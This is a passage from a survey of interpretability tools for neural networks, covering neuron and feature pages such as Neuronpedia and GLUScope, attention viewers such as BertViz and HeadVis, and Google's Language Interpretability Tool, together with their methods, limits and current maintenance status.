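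Some later tools sample in this way. According to Gerstner and Schütze, the neuron viewer in OpenAI's Transformer Debugger, a 2024 set of tools, displays texts from several ranges, such as the top 0.1% and the bottom 50% of activations. In *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, Goodfire explains that it also drew on the whole range when it asked Claude to label features. But sampling more widely cannot make up for kinds of text missing from the dataset.

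### DeepDecipher and searching by word

DeepDecipher, which Garde and colleagues released in 2023, added a search by token, so users could find a neuron without knowing its number. Each neuron's page combined three existing kinds of evidence: Neuroscope's texts, the GPT-4 descriptions from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, and graphs made with a method called Neuron to Graph. Programs could also retrieve this data through an API.

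Neuron to Graph takes a text that strongly activates a neuron and replaces the earlier tokens to see which ones affect its activation. The graph connects those tokens to the one where the neuron fires. For the craft-blog neuron, it should link "love" to "the", a connection that Neuroscope's colours don't show. At first, only one small model had these graphs.

Searching that model for "hello" returned seven neurons, while "hola" returned none. Garde and colleagues connect this to the English-language training data. A search for "apple" returned eight neurons. Judging by their graphs, five responded to the company and two to the fruit, and one was unclear.

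The "apple" result shows how a page can improve on a bare list of matches by letting a user separate two senses of a word. The failure to find "hola" neurons is weaker evidence, because the graphs come from top examples and the search would miss a neuron that responds to "hola" but responds more strongly to something else. Garde and colleagues acknowledge that all three methods depend on top examples, which may not represent a neuron's usual behaviour. They had not yet tested the site properly with users.

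### Neuronpedia: from a game to a catalogue

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small. Lin (2025) recounts in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that he started with data and code from OpenAI and examples from Neuroscope.

Lin wanted people to write the neuron descriptions, so he turned the site into a game with pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop. Players looked at the texts that activated a neuron most and either voted for an existing description or wrote a new one, which a language model scored. They submitted more than 10,000 descriptions, and half scored higher than GPT-4's. Players had an advantage because they could read the existing descriptions before writing their own, but the result suggests that GPT-4's first attempts could be improved considerably.

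Scoring a description cost about 24 cents, which Lin initially paid himself, so he limited how many each player could submit in a day. Players also found polysemantic neurons and asked for a way to record each meaning separately.

In early 2024, Lin closed the game because it addressed only one narrow research question, and rebuilt the site with the researcher Joseph Bloom for people who work with sparse autoencoders. The site now catalogued learned features, which are directions that can span many neurons, so it could in principle have a page for a concept like San Francisco.

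*Announcing Neuronpedia* says that top examples "can be misleading", which is another reason to go beyond the older design. The site began to run models on its own servers so that users could type in a sentence and see whether a feature responded. In one demonstration, a feature that seemed to be about Star Wars activated on the names Obi-Wan and Palpatine in a new sentence. A feature for science fiction in general would also pass this test, so a harder test would be a sentence that should leave a Star Wars feature inactive, such as one with names from other science fiction.

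A typical page on Neuronpedia shows short descriptions of a feature, the tokens it makes more or less likely, and its activation density. One feature with the description "references to neurons in brain-related contexts" most strongly promotes the tokens "neurons" and "neuron", followed by words such as "neuronal" and "hippocamp". Its density of 0.033% means it is active on about one token in 3,000. The token effects and density are useful because they do not depend on the choice of top texts. For example, a feature that supposedly detects a rare topic but is active on a tenth of all tokens must also respond to other things.

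Lin made Neuronpedia open source on March 31, 2025. By then, it covered 11 models and held more than 4 terabytes of data, including over 50 million descriptions. In late November 2026, the site listed more than 40 models and over 5 terabytes of data, and users could search more than 50 million features and other directions. Every page still has its own link, and users can collect pages in lists or embed them in other websites. The site also hosts attribution graphs and steering tools.

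On November 9, 2026, Neuronpedia returned to its original subject, neurons, with pages for 8.6 million of them in nine models. The post list in Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* also mentions 1.3 million community explanations. Even if each described a different new neuron, more than four in five of the new neurons would have no explanation.

### GLUScope and the "again" neuron

Gerstner and Schütze, who released GLUScope, their viewer for gated neurons, in February 2026, describe it as largely inspired by Neuroscope. A gated neuron of the common SwiGLU type compares the residual stream, x, with its two sets of input weights and multiplies the results:

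activation = Swish(g) · u, where g = w_gate · x and u = w_in · x

Swish(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g))

When g is large and positive, Swish(g) is close to g. When g is negative, Swish(g) is also negative, but it never falls below about −0.28.

The activation is therefore positive when g and u are both positive or both negative. If g and u are both 2, the activation is about 1.76 × 2 = 3.5. If g is −1.3 and u is −5, it is about −0.28 × −5 = 1.4. The second case would come lower in a list ranked by activation, even though its u is much larger in magnitude.

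This matters for a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B, an open model, which Gerstner and Schütze label 31.9634. Its output vector points towards the token "again", and both sets of input weights point away from it. GLUScope sorts its top texts by the signs of g and u:

| Sign of g | Sign of u | Activation | Pattern in the top texts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| + | + | Positive, up to 3.48 | None that is obvious |
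| + | − | Negative, down to −5.12 | The next token is usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead" |
| − | + | Negative | None that is obvious |
| − | − | Positive, up to 1.58 | "Again" is the next token or a plausible one |

A page in Neuroscope's style would list the largest positive activations, which come from the first row and have no obvious pattern. Adding the most negative ones would reveal the adverbs. Neither list would include the texts about "again", although they best explain the neuron's weights. In these texts, the stream already points towards "again", which makes g and u both negative and their product positive, so the neuron pushes "again" up further. A common example is the token "once", as in "once again".

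Relying on the weights alone would also have misled Gerstner and Schütze, who expected g and u to have the same sign most of the time because the two sets of input weights are so similar. Instead, g was positive and u negative for 67.7% of tokens, and both were negative for only 17.3%.

Sampling across the range of activations might have turned up some of the "again" texts, but they would have been mixed with weak examples from the first row, whereas sorting by sign separates them. This neuron was chosen to show what the tool can do, and even so, two of the four combinations had no clear meaning. It shows that older pages can miss an important pattern, but a single neuron can't establish how often that happens.

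GLUScope also doesn't provide a page for every neuron. Gerstner and Schütze publish only a few pages, arguing that nobody can look at them all, and let users create others. Running the model over 20 million tokens took about five days on one graphics processor. Each page then takes 30 to 60 seconds to make, so 300,000 neurons would take three and a half to seven months on one machine. The sample is much smaller than the billions of tokens used for Neuroscope. A pattern that occurs once in 10 million tokens would appear only about twice, too seldom to fill a list of 16 examples. The tool also can't directly handle mixture-of-experts models, such as DeepSeek's, which use only some of their MLP weights for each token.

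Neuronpedia had a related problem that spring with a small OpenAI model trained only on Python code. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) explain in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that both positive and negative activations carry meaning in this model, so its pages list them side by side. One neuron's most positive activations were on the keyword "for", and its most negative were on the function name "sorted".

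The choice of dataset mattered too. Ordinary Python files contain comments and variable names with words this model had never seen, and those words produced top examples that nobody could interpret. Lin and colleagues removed them from the files. They also had to replace the usual automated descriptions, which had labelled neurons with phrases as vague as "snippets of code".

### Stored pages and live tests

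Once the computing is done, the site needs little more than storage. As with LSTMVis and ActiVis, stored pages open quickly but cover only inputs chosen beforehand. If a reader thinks that neuron 4b:373 detects round things in general, not just wheels, and its images include no plates or clock faces, the reader can't use the page to check.

A live tool lets readers test a neuron on inputs they choose. This makes it better for testing a hypothesis, because they can look for inputs that would prove it wrong. However, it needs a server that keeps the model in memory for as long as the tool is online, and it doesn't show users where to start. *Interactive Layerscope* describes being "stymied", when using a live version of Neuroscope, by the question of which neuron to look at. It instead draws the activations of a whole layer at once, using a list of powers of 10 as a test input. It recommends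 this particularly for smaller models, where a layer has few enough neurons to fit in one picture.

Neuronpedia combines stored pages with live testing. By 2024, a user could run a sentence through about 300,000 features for GPT-2 Small, sort them by activation, and open the stored page for any that looked interesting. The examples on that page suggest what the feature means, and the user can check this with another live test. For most purposes this is better than either approach alone, but it requires continued funding for servers.

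### Which sites still work

Only some of these tools are known to be available in late 2026:

| Site | Latest known status |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI Microscope | Uncertain; the announcement is online and still links to it |
| Neuroscope | Described as a working site in February 2026, but without newer models |
| DeepDecipher | Uncertain |
| Neuronpedia | Online and growing in November 2026 |
| GLUScope | Online when released in February 2026 |
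| Goodfire's Llama 3 demo | Deprecated in February 2026 |

OpenAI's announcement has no notice that Microscope has closed, but the tool may not still load. A separate site offers a similar tool for InceptionV1 only. Its page *conv2d0 · Channel 0* has places for a generated image and the ten ImageNet photographs that most activate the channel, each with a crop of the region most responsible for the activation.

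In September 2024, Goodfire released a live demo that let people chat with Llama 3 8B, see which features had most influenced a reply, and turn those features up or down. Goodfire argued at the time that people can understand such a technology only by using it. Readers can still study the method in Goodfire's online article about the demo, but they can no longer try it there. Neuronpedia still lists Goodfire's autoencoder for Llama 3.3 70B, one of the models that the company's API had served.

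Neuronpedia could close, since it depends on grants and other outside support. But Lin has published its code and data, so another organization could restore the pages. Microscope has some protection too. VentureBeat reported that its images carried a Creative Commons licence. Lucid is open source, so researchers with the original networks could also generate the images again. If the links stop working, a label such as 4c:447 will still identify the car detector, provided its author recorded the version of InceptionV1.

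## Diagrams of attention: BertViz

BertViz, a free notebook tool by Jesse Vig of the Palo Alto Research Center, draws each head's attention weights as lines between tokens. Neuroscope's colours do not show how attention heads carry information between tokens, such as from "love" to a later "the".

### How a head computes its weights

A head multiplies each token's vector by one matrix to get a query and by another to get a key. To decide how much token i should draw on token j, it compares the query of i with the key of j:

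weight from i to j = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_l exp(q_i · k_l / √d)

Here d is the number of elements in each query and key, and the sum runs over all the tokens the head can attend to. This is a softmax, so the weights for each token i add up to 1.

Suppose a GPT-style head is processing "slept" in "the cat slept". Its queries and keys have 4 elements, instead of the 64 in GPT-2 small, and the query for "slept" is (2, 1, 0, 1).

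| Token | Key | Query × key, element by element | Sum | Sum ÷ √4 | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the | (0, 1, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.114 |
| cat | (2, 1, 0, 1) | (4, 1, 0, 1) | 6 | 3 | 0.844 |
| slept | (0, 1, 2, −1) | (0, 1, 0, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0.042 |

"Cat" gets most of the weight because of the first element, which adds 4 to its sum and nothing to the others. The second element adds 1 to all three sums and has no effect on the weights, since a softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

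The vectors that the head averages with these weights are called values. BertViz does not display them, though Vig planned to add them.

### Three views

Llion Jones, a co-inventor of the transformer, made an attention viewer in 2017 for the Tensor2Tensor software library. It overlaid the attention patterns of several heads in a layer. *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (Vig, 2019) adapts this viewer to BERT and GPT-2 and adds two new views. Vig credits Jones and says that BertViz's head view closely follows the original.

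The head view prints the text twice, in two columns. Lines connect each token on the left to the tokens it attends to on the right. Each head has its own colour, and larger weights have thicker lines. If "slept" attended mostly to "cat", a user would see a thick line between them and faint lines from "slept" to two other tokens. BERT can take a pair of sentences as input, and the user can choose to see only the lines from one sentence to the other.

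The model view shows a thumbnail of every head's attention pattern in a grid, with a row for each layer and a column for each head. The largest version of BERT has 24 layers of 16 heads, which makes 384 patterns for a single input. The thumbnails are too small to show the words, but they show the rough shape of each pattern, and clicking one enlarges it.

The neuron view follows the calculation for one token from left to right, much like the table above. It has columns for the query, the keys, their element-by-element products, the sums of those products and the final attention weights. Positive numbers are blue and negative ones are orange. "Neuron" here means one element of a query or key, not a hidden unit of an MLP block.

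With these views, Vig found GPT-2 heads that attend to the previous word and others that connect the items in a list or the parts of an acronym. Many heads put all their attention on the first token, which he suggested happens when the text lacks whatever they respond to. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so it always has to attend to something. A thick line to the first token may therefore mean that the head is inactive.

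### What the use cases establish

Vig's second paper on the tool, *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (2019), describes three uses for it. The first is detecting gender bias. Vig gave the small version of GPT-2 the prompt "The doctor asked the nurse a question. She", and the model's continuation implied that "She" was the nurse. When he replaced "She" with "He", the model continued with "asked her if she ever had a heart attack", as if "He" were the doctor. In an attention head that appears to link pronouns to people, "She" attended strongly to "nurse", while "He" attended more to "doctor".

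The two continuations suggest bias, but the diagram does not show that this head caused it. The diagram is a good reason to switch the head off and see whether the continuations change, but Vig did not do this, and he reports only this one pair of prompts.

The model view can also help find heads that matter for a task. A model that detects paraphrases has to compare two sentences, so heads that connect the sentences are obvious candidates. In BERT's grid, these heads have a cross-hatched pattern that is easy to spot. However, the paper does not test whether a paraphrase detector relies on them.

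The last use is linking neurons to model behaviour. In one GPT-2 head, attention fades as the distance between tokens grows. The neuron view showed that the queries were nearly identical for every token except the first, so the content of the text seemed to matter little. It also showed that a few elements produced most of the fading. Vig proposed changing these elements to control how far back the head attends, perhaps further for a scientific text than for a children's story, but he did not test this.

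This analysis goes furthest beyond illustration, because the products of the query and key elements add up exactly to the attention score and readers can see which products matter. Its weakness is that the individual elements, like the coordinates of the residual stream, have no special status. Rotating all of a head's queries and keys together changes the elements but leaves every attention weight the same.

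### Does attention explain a prediction?

By the time Vig's papers appeared, researchers were already arguing about whether attention weights explain anything. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested the common assumption that the words with the largest weights are responsible for a model's output. They mainly used recurrent networks that read a text in both directions, then apply a single layer of attention and make a prediction. The tasks included classifying film reviews, diagnosing patients from hospital notes and answering questions. They did not test transformers.

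One of Jain and Wallace's examples is a negative film review. The network put much of its attention on "waste", from "what a waste of time", and gave the review a score of 0.01, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive. When they moved the attention to other words, chiefly "was", and left the rest of the network unchanged, the score was still 0.01. Heatmaps of the two sets of weights would suggest that different words were responsible for the same score. Shuffling the weights at random changed the score by a median of only 0.006.

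The results were similar across most of the datasets. The attention weights could often be made almost as different from the originals as possible while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01. Attention also agreed only weakly with the gradient, which measures how sensitive the prediction is to each word. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the average was about 0.37 for film reviews and 0.1 for posts about hockey and baseball. For a simpler network that processed each word separately, the average was about 0.65 on both.

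Given that contrast, a likely cause is that a recurrent network mixes information from neighbouring words before it applies attention, so the vector at "was" may already contain information about "waste". The main exception was patients with diabetes, for whom changing the attention did change the prediction. Jain and Wallace think this is because a few words in the notes reveal the diagnosis.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied with experiments on the same kind of recurrent network, using only tasks with two possible answers. They objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. They also argued that attention can be one explanation of a prediction without being the only one.

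Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the tasks needed attention. On the news dataset and the newsgroup dataset, networks that weighted every word equally did almost as well as those with learned weights, so changing the weights there reveals little about attention. They also retrained the network from eight random starting points. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied widely between runs, so the differences that Jain and Wallace found are less surprising.

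Next, they trained a single network to copy the original's predictions on a whole dataset while attending to different words. This worked, although the weights usually differed less than those chosen text by text. To find out whether the new weights were as informative as the originals, they used both to guide a simple network that sees each word in isolation. Higher scores are better, with a maximum of 1:

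| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Film reviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.888 |
| From the original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| From the network trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.700 |

The original weights were the most useful, so they do contain information about which words matter. But on another medical task, classifying types of anaemia, the alternative weights were just as useful.

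The two teams disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter were convinced that attention and gradients agree only weakly, and they confirmed that very different weights can lead to the same predictions. Jain and Wallace accepted that a prediction may have several plausible explanations. Their results support using attention to suggest which words may be important, but not to prove that a prediction depended on them. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) cites later work arguing that whether attention explains a prediction depends heavily on the task, which fits the diabetes result.

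Neither set of experiments applies directly to BertViz, which displays models with many layers of attention. But transformers also mix information between tokens, so after the first layers a line to "was" may again have little to do with the word "was". The length of the value vectors matters too. If the value vector for "the" in the three-token example were ten times as long as the one for "cat", "the" would contribute more to the average despite its smaller weight. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists several attempts to improve attention-based explanations, including a method that corrects for this. It also cites researchers who question the need for such improvements when saliency methods already exist.

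*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports a similar problem in a language model that was told not to use a particular word. In cases where the model was otherwise very likely to use it, attention to the forbidden word in the instruction averaged 0.011 when the model disobeyed and 0.012 when it obeyed. Attention to "Do not" averaged 0.006 in both cases. Average attention therefore did not indicate whether the model would obey, though averaging over all heads could hide a few that behaved differently.

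### Why neuron pages leave attention out

A neuron has one activation for each token, so a page can display its activations by colouring the text. An attention head has a weight for each pair of tokens, so a single GPT-style head has about 525,000 weights for a text of 1,024 tokens, far too many to draw as lines.

A head's behavior is also harder to summarize than a neuron's. A neuron's page can list the tokens that its output vector promotes, but a head's output depends on which token it attends to and what information is there. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason why heads are harder to visualize than neurons.

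Adding lines to a neuron's page would often not explain the neuron, because information may pass through several heads in different layers before reaching it. The number of possible routes grows exponentially with the number of layers.

Single heads may not be the right things to display. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained networks to imitate an attention layer using learned features. When each feature could use only one head, the network usually needed two to four times as many active features to be equally accurate. This suggests that models spread some attention behaviours across several heads, though the team describes its results as preliminary.

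Anthropic's first attribution graphs avoided these difficulties by freezing the attention patterns, so they could not explain why a model attended where it did.

### Explaining attention through features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled this gap. They used sparse autoencoders to describe the token doing the attending and the token it attends to as sums of features. The score between the two tokens, before the softmax, then splits into contributions from pairs of features:

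contribution of features m and n = a_m · b_n · (f_mᵀ W f_n)

Here a_m is the activation of feature m at the attending token, b_n is the activation of feature n at the other token, and f_m and f_n are the features' directions. W combines the head's query and key matrices. If the activations are 2 and 3 and the last factor is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. Other terms cover constants and anything the features don't capture.

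This display, like BertViz's neuron view, splits an attention score into products, but its parts are features that researchers can describe in words. Rotating the queries and keys does not affect these parts.

In one of their examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, which the first graphs had not fully explained. Option B is 1945. The important heads attend to tokens with a "correct answer" feature, and more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. To test this, the team weakened the feature on option B and added it to A or C, and they report that the results supported their explanation.

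The team also used the method to study how Haiku answers whether a banana is yellow. One group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and another group does so when they don't. The team had expected Haiku to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear sign of this. When they replaced a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to the heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". This is much stronger evidence than the doctor and nurse diagrams, because the team tested the suspected cause by changing it.

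The method explains scores, but a token's final weight also depends on the other tokens' scores. In the three-token example, raising the scaled score for "the" from 1 to 3 would reduce the weight on "cat" from 0.84 to 0.49, even though the score for "cat" stayed the same. Kamath and colleagues can see every token's score, but they can't automatically find which competing tokens matter. In another experiment, they had to change 3% to 10% of the model's heads to get an effect, probably because later heads compensate when an earlier one stops attending.

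### From one prompt to many

BertViz shows what a head does on a single input. *exBERT*, by Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann, added a way to search a collection of texts for tokens with similar vectors. Strobelt and Gehrmann had built a search for similar passages into LSTMVis in 2016.

HeadVis, which Anthropic released in May 2026, goes further by showing how a head behaves across a large dataset. Luger and colleagues say that earlier attention viewers inspired it. They describe one that explained BERT's attention within a single prompt at the neuron level, and this description fits BertViz. To avoid showing too many lines, HeadVis colours each token according to its largest attention weight. Hovering over a token shows where it attends, and the user can look up which pairs of features produced the score.

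Using many texts revealed behaviour that would not have been visible in a single prompt. Researchers had studied one head because it helps Haiku track line width, but they found that it also connects the pieces of long words and the two parts of a year, such as "1" and "776" in 1776. Like a polysemantic neuron, this head has several unrelated roles, so the GPT-2 head that seemed to link pronouns to people may have other roles too.

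Another head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a" with a weight of 0.87. In BertViz, the line between these two words would have looked like noise. Luger and colleagues traced the attention to an earlier head, which had copied information about Zambia to the "a". When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. In this large transformer, the head responded to the copied information rather than to the word "a" itself, a problem that Jain and Wallace had suspected in recurrent networks.

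### Whether people still use BertViz

BertViz is still available and receives occasional maintenance. According to ecosyste.ms, Vig created the repository in December 2018, and as of April 2025 nobody had updated it since August 2023. Work later resumed, and RepoPi's *BertViz* dates the latest change to January 8, 2026. According to DepScope's *bertviz*, people download the package about 3,100 times a week. That figure may include automatic installations, and it does not distinguish research from teaching. Packt's *Transformer visualization with BertViz* is a textbook section that teaches readers to use the tool.

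The head and model views work with most models from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, but the neuron view supports only BERT, its variant RoBERTa, and GPT-2. Long texts and large models slow the tool down. PyPI's *BertViz* page also warns that attention weights do not necessarily explain a prediction. To explain predictions, it recommends saliency methods in Ecco or in the Language Interpretability Tool, which has its own attention display.

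## Editing inputs and comparing test examples: the Language Interpretability Tool

The Language Interpretability Tool (LIT), which Google released in 2020, is a browser-based tool for studying how a language model behaves across a set of test examples and how its answers change when a user edits the input. Like BertViz, which shows what attention heads do on a single text, LIT can display attention. It also has panels for saliency maps and for the vectors a layer produces, but most of its panels use only the model's inputs and outputs.

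Tenney, Wexler and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Language Interpretability Tool* that some earlier tools computed only overall scores, while others explained one example at a time. Switching between them could take days. Google Research's *The Language Interpretability Tool (LIT)* (2020) describes LIT as a joint project of the company's Language team and People + AI Research group (PAIR).

### Panels that share a selection

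LIT's data table has one row for each test example. Other panels show the same examples as points on a rotating map, arrange them by score, or count how often the model gave each answer when a particular answer was correct. A metrics table shows measures such as accuracy. When the user selects examples in one panel, the others update to match.

Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 film reviews right. The user selects a cluster of 50 reviews on the map, and the metrics table shows an accuracy of 60% for them. These 50 reviews contain 20 of the 100 errors, so they are a good place to start reading. The user can page through them and save them as a named subset, called a "slice". ActiVis also let users define groups of examples, but its main display showed each group's average neuron activations, while LIT scores the model's answers.

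An editor lets the user change any example and immediately see the new prediction. LIT can also generate altered copies automatically, in several ways:

- Word replacement swaps chosen words, such as "great" for "terrible", across the dataset.
- Back-translation translates a text into another language and back, which usually produces a paraphrase.
- HotFlip, an adversarial method, uses gradients to look for small changes that reverse the prediction.

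A paraphrase should leave the prediction unchanged, while changing "great" to "terrible" should usually reverse it. LIT's generators can make mistakes, however. Back-translation might lose a "not", and changing "great" to "terrible" in "not great" gives "not terrible", which isn't the opposite. Users can correct the labels of generated examples before adding them to the dataset, and LIT records which original each one came from.

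LIT duplicates its panels to compare two models on the same data or one model on two examples. With two models, the user can select all the examples on which they disagree. Tenney and colleagues describe an example that only one of two sentiment classifiers got right. The saliency maps highlighted the same words for both classifiers, so the maps could not explain the disagreement.

### How LIT chooses its panels

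Language models take different inputs and return different outputs, so LIT requires each model and dataset to declare its own in a list called a "spec". Each entry has a name and a type. For a model that decides whether one sentence implies another, the inputs are two pieces of text called "premise" and "hypothesis". The output is a set of class probabilities, with a pointer to the dataset field that holds the correct label. LIT reads these types and displays the panels that can use them:

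| Type of output the model declares | What LIT can display |
| --- | --- |
| Class probabilities, with a pointer to the correct label | Predictions, accuracy and a table of errors |
| Embeddings (vectors that represent the text) | A map of the examples |
| Gradients for each token | Gradient-based saliency maps |
| Attention weights | Attention diagrams |

A model that returns only probabilities still works with the editor and the metrics table. LIT can also use LIME to make a saliency map for it, which involves altering the input many times and recording how the prediction changes. LIT can therefore work with models on remote servers and in any framework that Python can call.

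LIT's drawback is that it has little information about a model's internal structure. Methods that need to change values inside the model, such as integrated gradients, therefore take more code in LIT than in tools designed for one framework. BertViz's neuron view shows more detail but supports fewer models.

### Three case studies

The first case study tested whether a BERT sentiment classifier could handle negation. Searching for "not" in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews, returned 56 examples. The model classified all of them correctly, but this alone does not show that it could handle negation. If most were negative, a model that associated "not" with negative sentiment would also score well.

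Tenney and colleagues therefore edited one of them, "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie", which the model had correctly labelled negative. The prediction became strongly positive when they removed "not", and mildly positive when they instead changed "ultimate" to "worst". The second edit is more informative, because a model that treated "not" and "worst" as separate bad signs should have labelled the sentence negative. But this is one sentence, and a better test would make similar edits to many of the others. The perfect score also leaves some doubt, because a model that got 5% of such sentences wrong in general would still make no errors on a random sample of 56 about 6% of the time.

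In the second case study, Tenney and colleagues looked for gender bias in a model that works out whom a pronoun refers to. The test set, Winogender, has sentences with a worker, such as a technician, and another person, such as a customer. The researchers selected sentences in which the pronoun refers to the worker and fewer than 25% of US workers in that occupation are women. The model was right 83% of the time for male pronouns and 37.5% for female ones. If there were equal numbers of each, the combined accuracy would be about 60%, which would hide the difference.

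This is much better evidence of bias than Vig's example of the doctor and the nurse, because it is a rate over many sentences instead of a single pair. Winogender's sentences also come in versions that differ only in the pronoun, so the occupations and the wording cannot explain the gap. But the result does not show which part of the model is responsible, which Vig was trying to find out with attention diagrams.

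The third case study traced an error in a news summary by T5, a Google model that generates text. The summary said that the cricketer Alastair Cook "was replaces as captain by former captain". LIT showed that the model had given "by" a probability of 28.7%. Tenney and colleagues then retrieved the 25 training examples whose vectors were most similar. These contained "captain" 34 times, "former" 16 times and "replaced by" 3 times, which suggested that the model had learned the phrase from its training data.

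This explanation is plausible but weak. Training examples similar to a story about a cricket captain will contain the word "captain", whether or not they caused the error. To test the explanation, researchers could remove those examples, retrain the model and see whether the error disappears. As the paper acknowledges, the case study loosely follows an earlier one by Strobelt and colleagues for their tool Seq2Seq-Vis. Sebastian Gehrmann, who had worked on LSTMVis, co-wrote both papers.

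### Sequence Salience

In 2020, LIT's interface could handle about 10,000 examples at once, far fewer than tools that compute scores offline could handle. Version 0.5, released in 2022, performed better on datasets of up to 100,000 examples, according to PAIR's *Releases*. With that version, PAIR also renamed the tool the Learning Interpretability Tool, because it now supported images and tables as well as text.

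Version 1.1 added Sequence Salience, a module for language models that generate text. As Tenney, Mullins and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience*, explain, a user selects part of a response and sees a heatmap of the text before it. The module offers two ways to score each earlier token:

gradient norm: s_i = ‖g_i‖

gradient times input: s_i = g_i · e_i

Here e_i is the vector for token i, and g_i is the gradient of the model's score for the selected text with respect to e_i. The second formula applies the activation-times-gradient method from the Building Blocks interfaces to the input.

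A prompt can have thousands of tokens, so users can combine the scores into words, sentences or paragraphs. The module adds up the scores in each segment, which can favour longer segments. A sentence of 20 tokens that each score 0.02 totals 0.4, while a phrase of two tokens that each score 0.15 totals only 0.3. Tenney and colleagues acknowledge this bias but say it did not seem to be a major problem in the cases they tried.

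In their main example, a developer has written a prompt that recommends dishes from a menu. For a user who likes cheese but can't eat eggs, Google's small Gemma model recommends quiche Lorraine as "worth trying". The heatmap highlights a line of analysis in one of the prompt's worked examples. That line correctly identifies onions in onion soup as something the example's diner dislikes, but the next line recommends the soup anyway. After the developer corrects that recommendation, the model stops recommending the quiche.

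PAIR's *Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience*, a tutorial, describes what happened to both the heatmap and the answer after this edit and two others:

| Edit to the prompt | Effect on the heatmap | Effect on the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct the onion soup recommendation | Little change | Changed from wrong to right |
| Move two guiding principles to after the worked examples | Large change | Similar meaning, but shorter |
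| Remove calculator notes from a maths problem | Focused more on the relevant numbers | Still wrong |

The change in the heatmap was not a good guide to the change in the answer in any of these cases. The heatmap helped the developer find the faulty example, but the developer still had to read the text to notice the mistake and edit it to confirm the cause. Tenney and colleagues say most such methods do not causally predict a model's behaviour and should serve as heuristics. Three demonstrations on small models cannot show how often the heatmaps help.

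Sequence Salience kept LIT's editing and side-by-side comparison, but it explains one response at a time. The tutorial lists analyzing heatmaps over many examples as an open research problem. So for text-generating models, LIT's newest method lacked the connection to a whole test set that had distinguished the original tool.

### Whether Google still maintains LIT

LIT still works but has had no new release since Google's *lit-nlp 1.3.1* (2024) came out on December 20, 2024. Ecosyste.ms' *lit-nlp* still listed that version as the latest at the start of December 2026, with 6,641 downloads in the previous month, some of which may be automatic. Developers changed the code as recently as May 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms.

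PAIR's project page, *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)*, still describes the tool as "under active development by a small team", which seems out of date. In *Prompt debugging with LIT*, Google still recommends it to developers who use Gemma. Researchers also continue to cite LIT, for example in *Exposing the Unsaid* (2026), a paper on visualizing hidden bias in language models.

### From editing text to editing activations

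Unlike LIT, most later interfaces for neurons and features do not measure a model's accuracy on a dataset. Neuronpedia shows how often a feature is active, which does not measure the model's performance. One likely reason is that LIT's metrics require correct answers to compare with the model's, which researchers studying what a neuron responds to usually don't have.

To test how a model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas, a LIT user would replace "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt. Hanna and colleagues instead changed features inside the model. Editing the prompt cannot show which features control the answer, but it tests the model on text that someone might write. Large changes to activations can put the model in a state that no ordinary text would produce.

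Some tools still combine the two approaches. *KnowThyself* (Prasai, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a chat interface that can display attention with BertViz and also measure bias over datasets of prompts. A user can ask how a model attends to the word "she", then ask whether its answers show gender bias. The interface treats these as separate tasks, so the user has to work out whether the attention pattern is related to the bias score. In LIT, selecting examples would update both the attention panel and the bias panel.

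### Comparing responses and reading transcripts

LIT's focus on groups of test cases is more common in tools for studying only a model's outputs. *LLM Comparator* (Kahng, Wexler and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google tool for comparing two models' responses to the same prompts. Another language model rates each pair of responses. The tool shows how often each model wins on each type of prompt, such as coding, and the user can select a type to read those responses. More than 400 people used the tool in its first three months.

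Minsuk Kahng, the first author of the ActiVis paper, also led this work, and four of his co-authors had worked on LIT. The earlier tools probably influenced this work, but the shared authorship does not prove it. In a user study, two of the six participants spent much of their time reading individual responses. One said this was necessary because the automatic rater was not always right.

Docent, from the AI research organization Transluce, applies a similar approach to agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. The record of an agent's work, called a transcript, can be too long to read in full. Docent uses language models to summarize transcripts, search them for a behaviour and group the results (Meng, Huang and colleagues, *Introducing Docent*, 2025). Users can also edit a step in a transcript and resume the agent from that point, much as a LIT user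 edits a sentence and reruns the model.

Docent resembles LIT, but its announcement does not credit LIT or include the LIT paper among its 16 references. The team does thank Martin Wattenberg for feedback. He co-wrote the paper on the What-If Tool, an earlier Google program for testing edited inputs, but the acknowledgment is not enough to show that the idea came from that tool.

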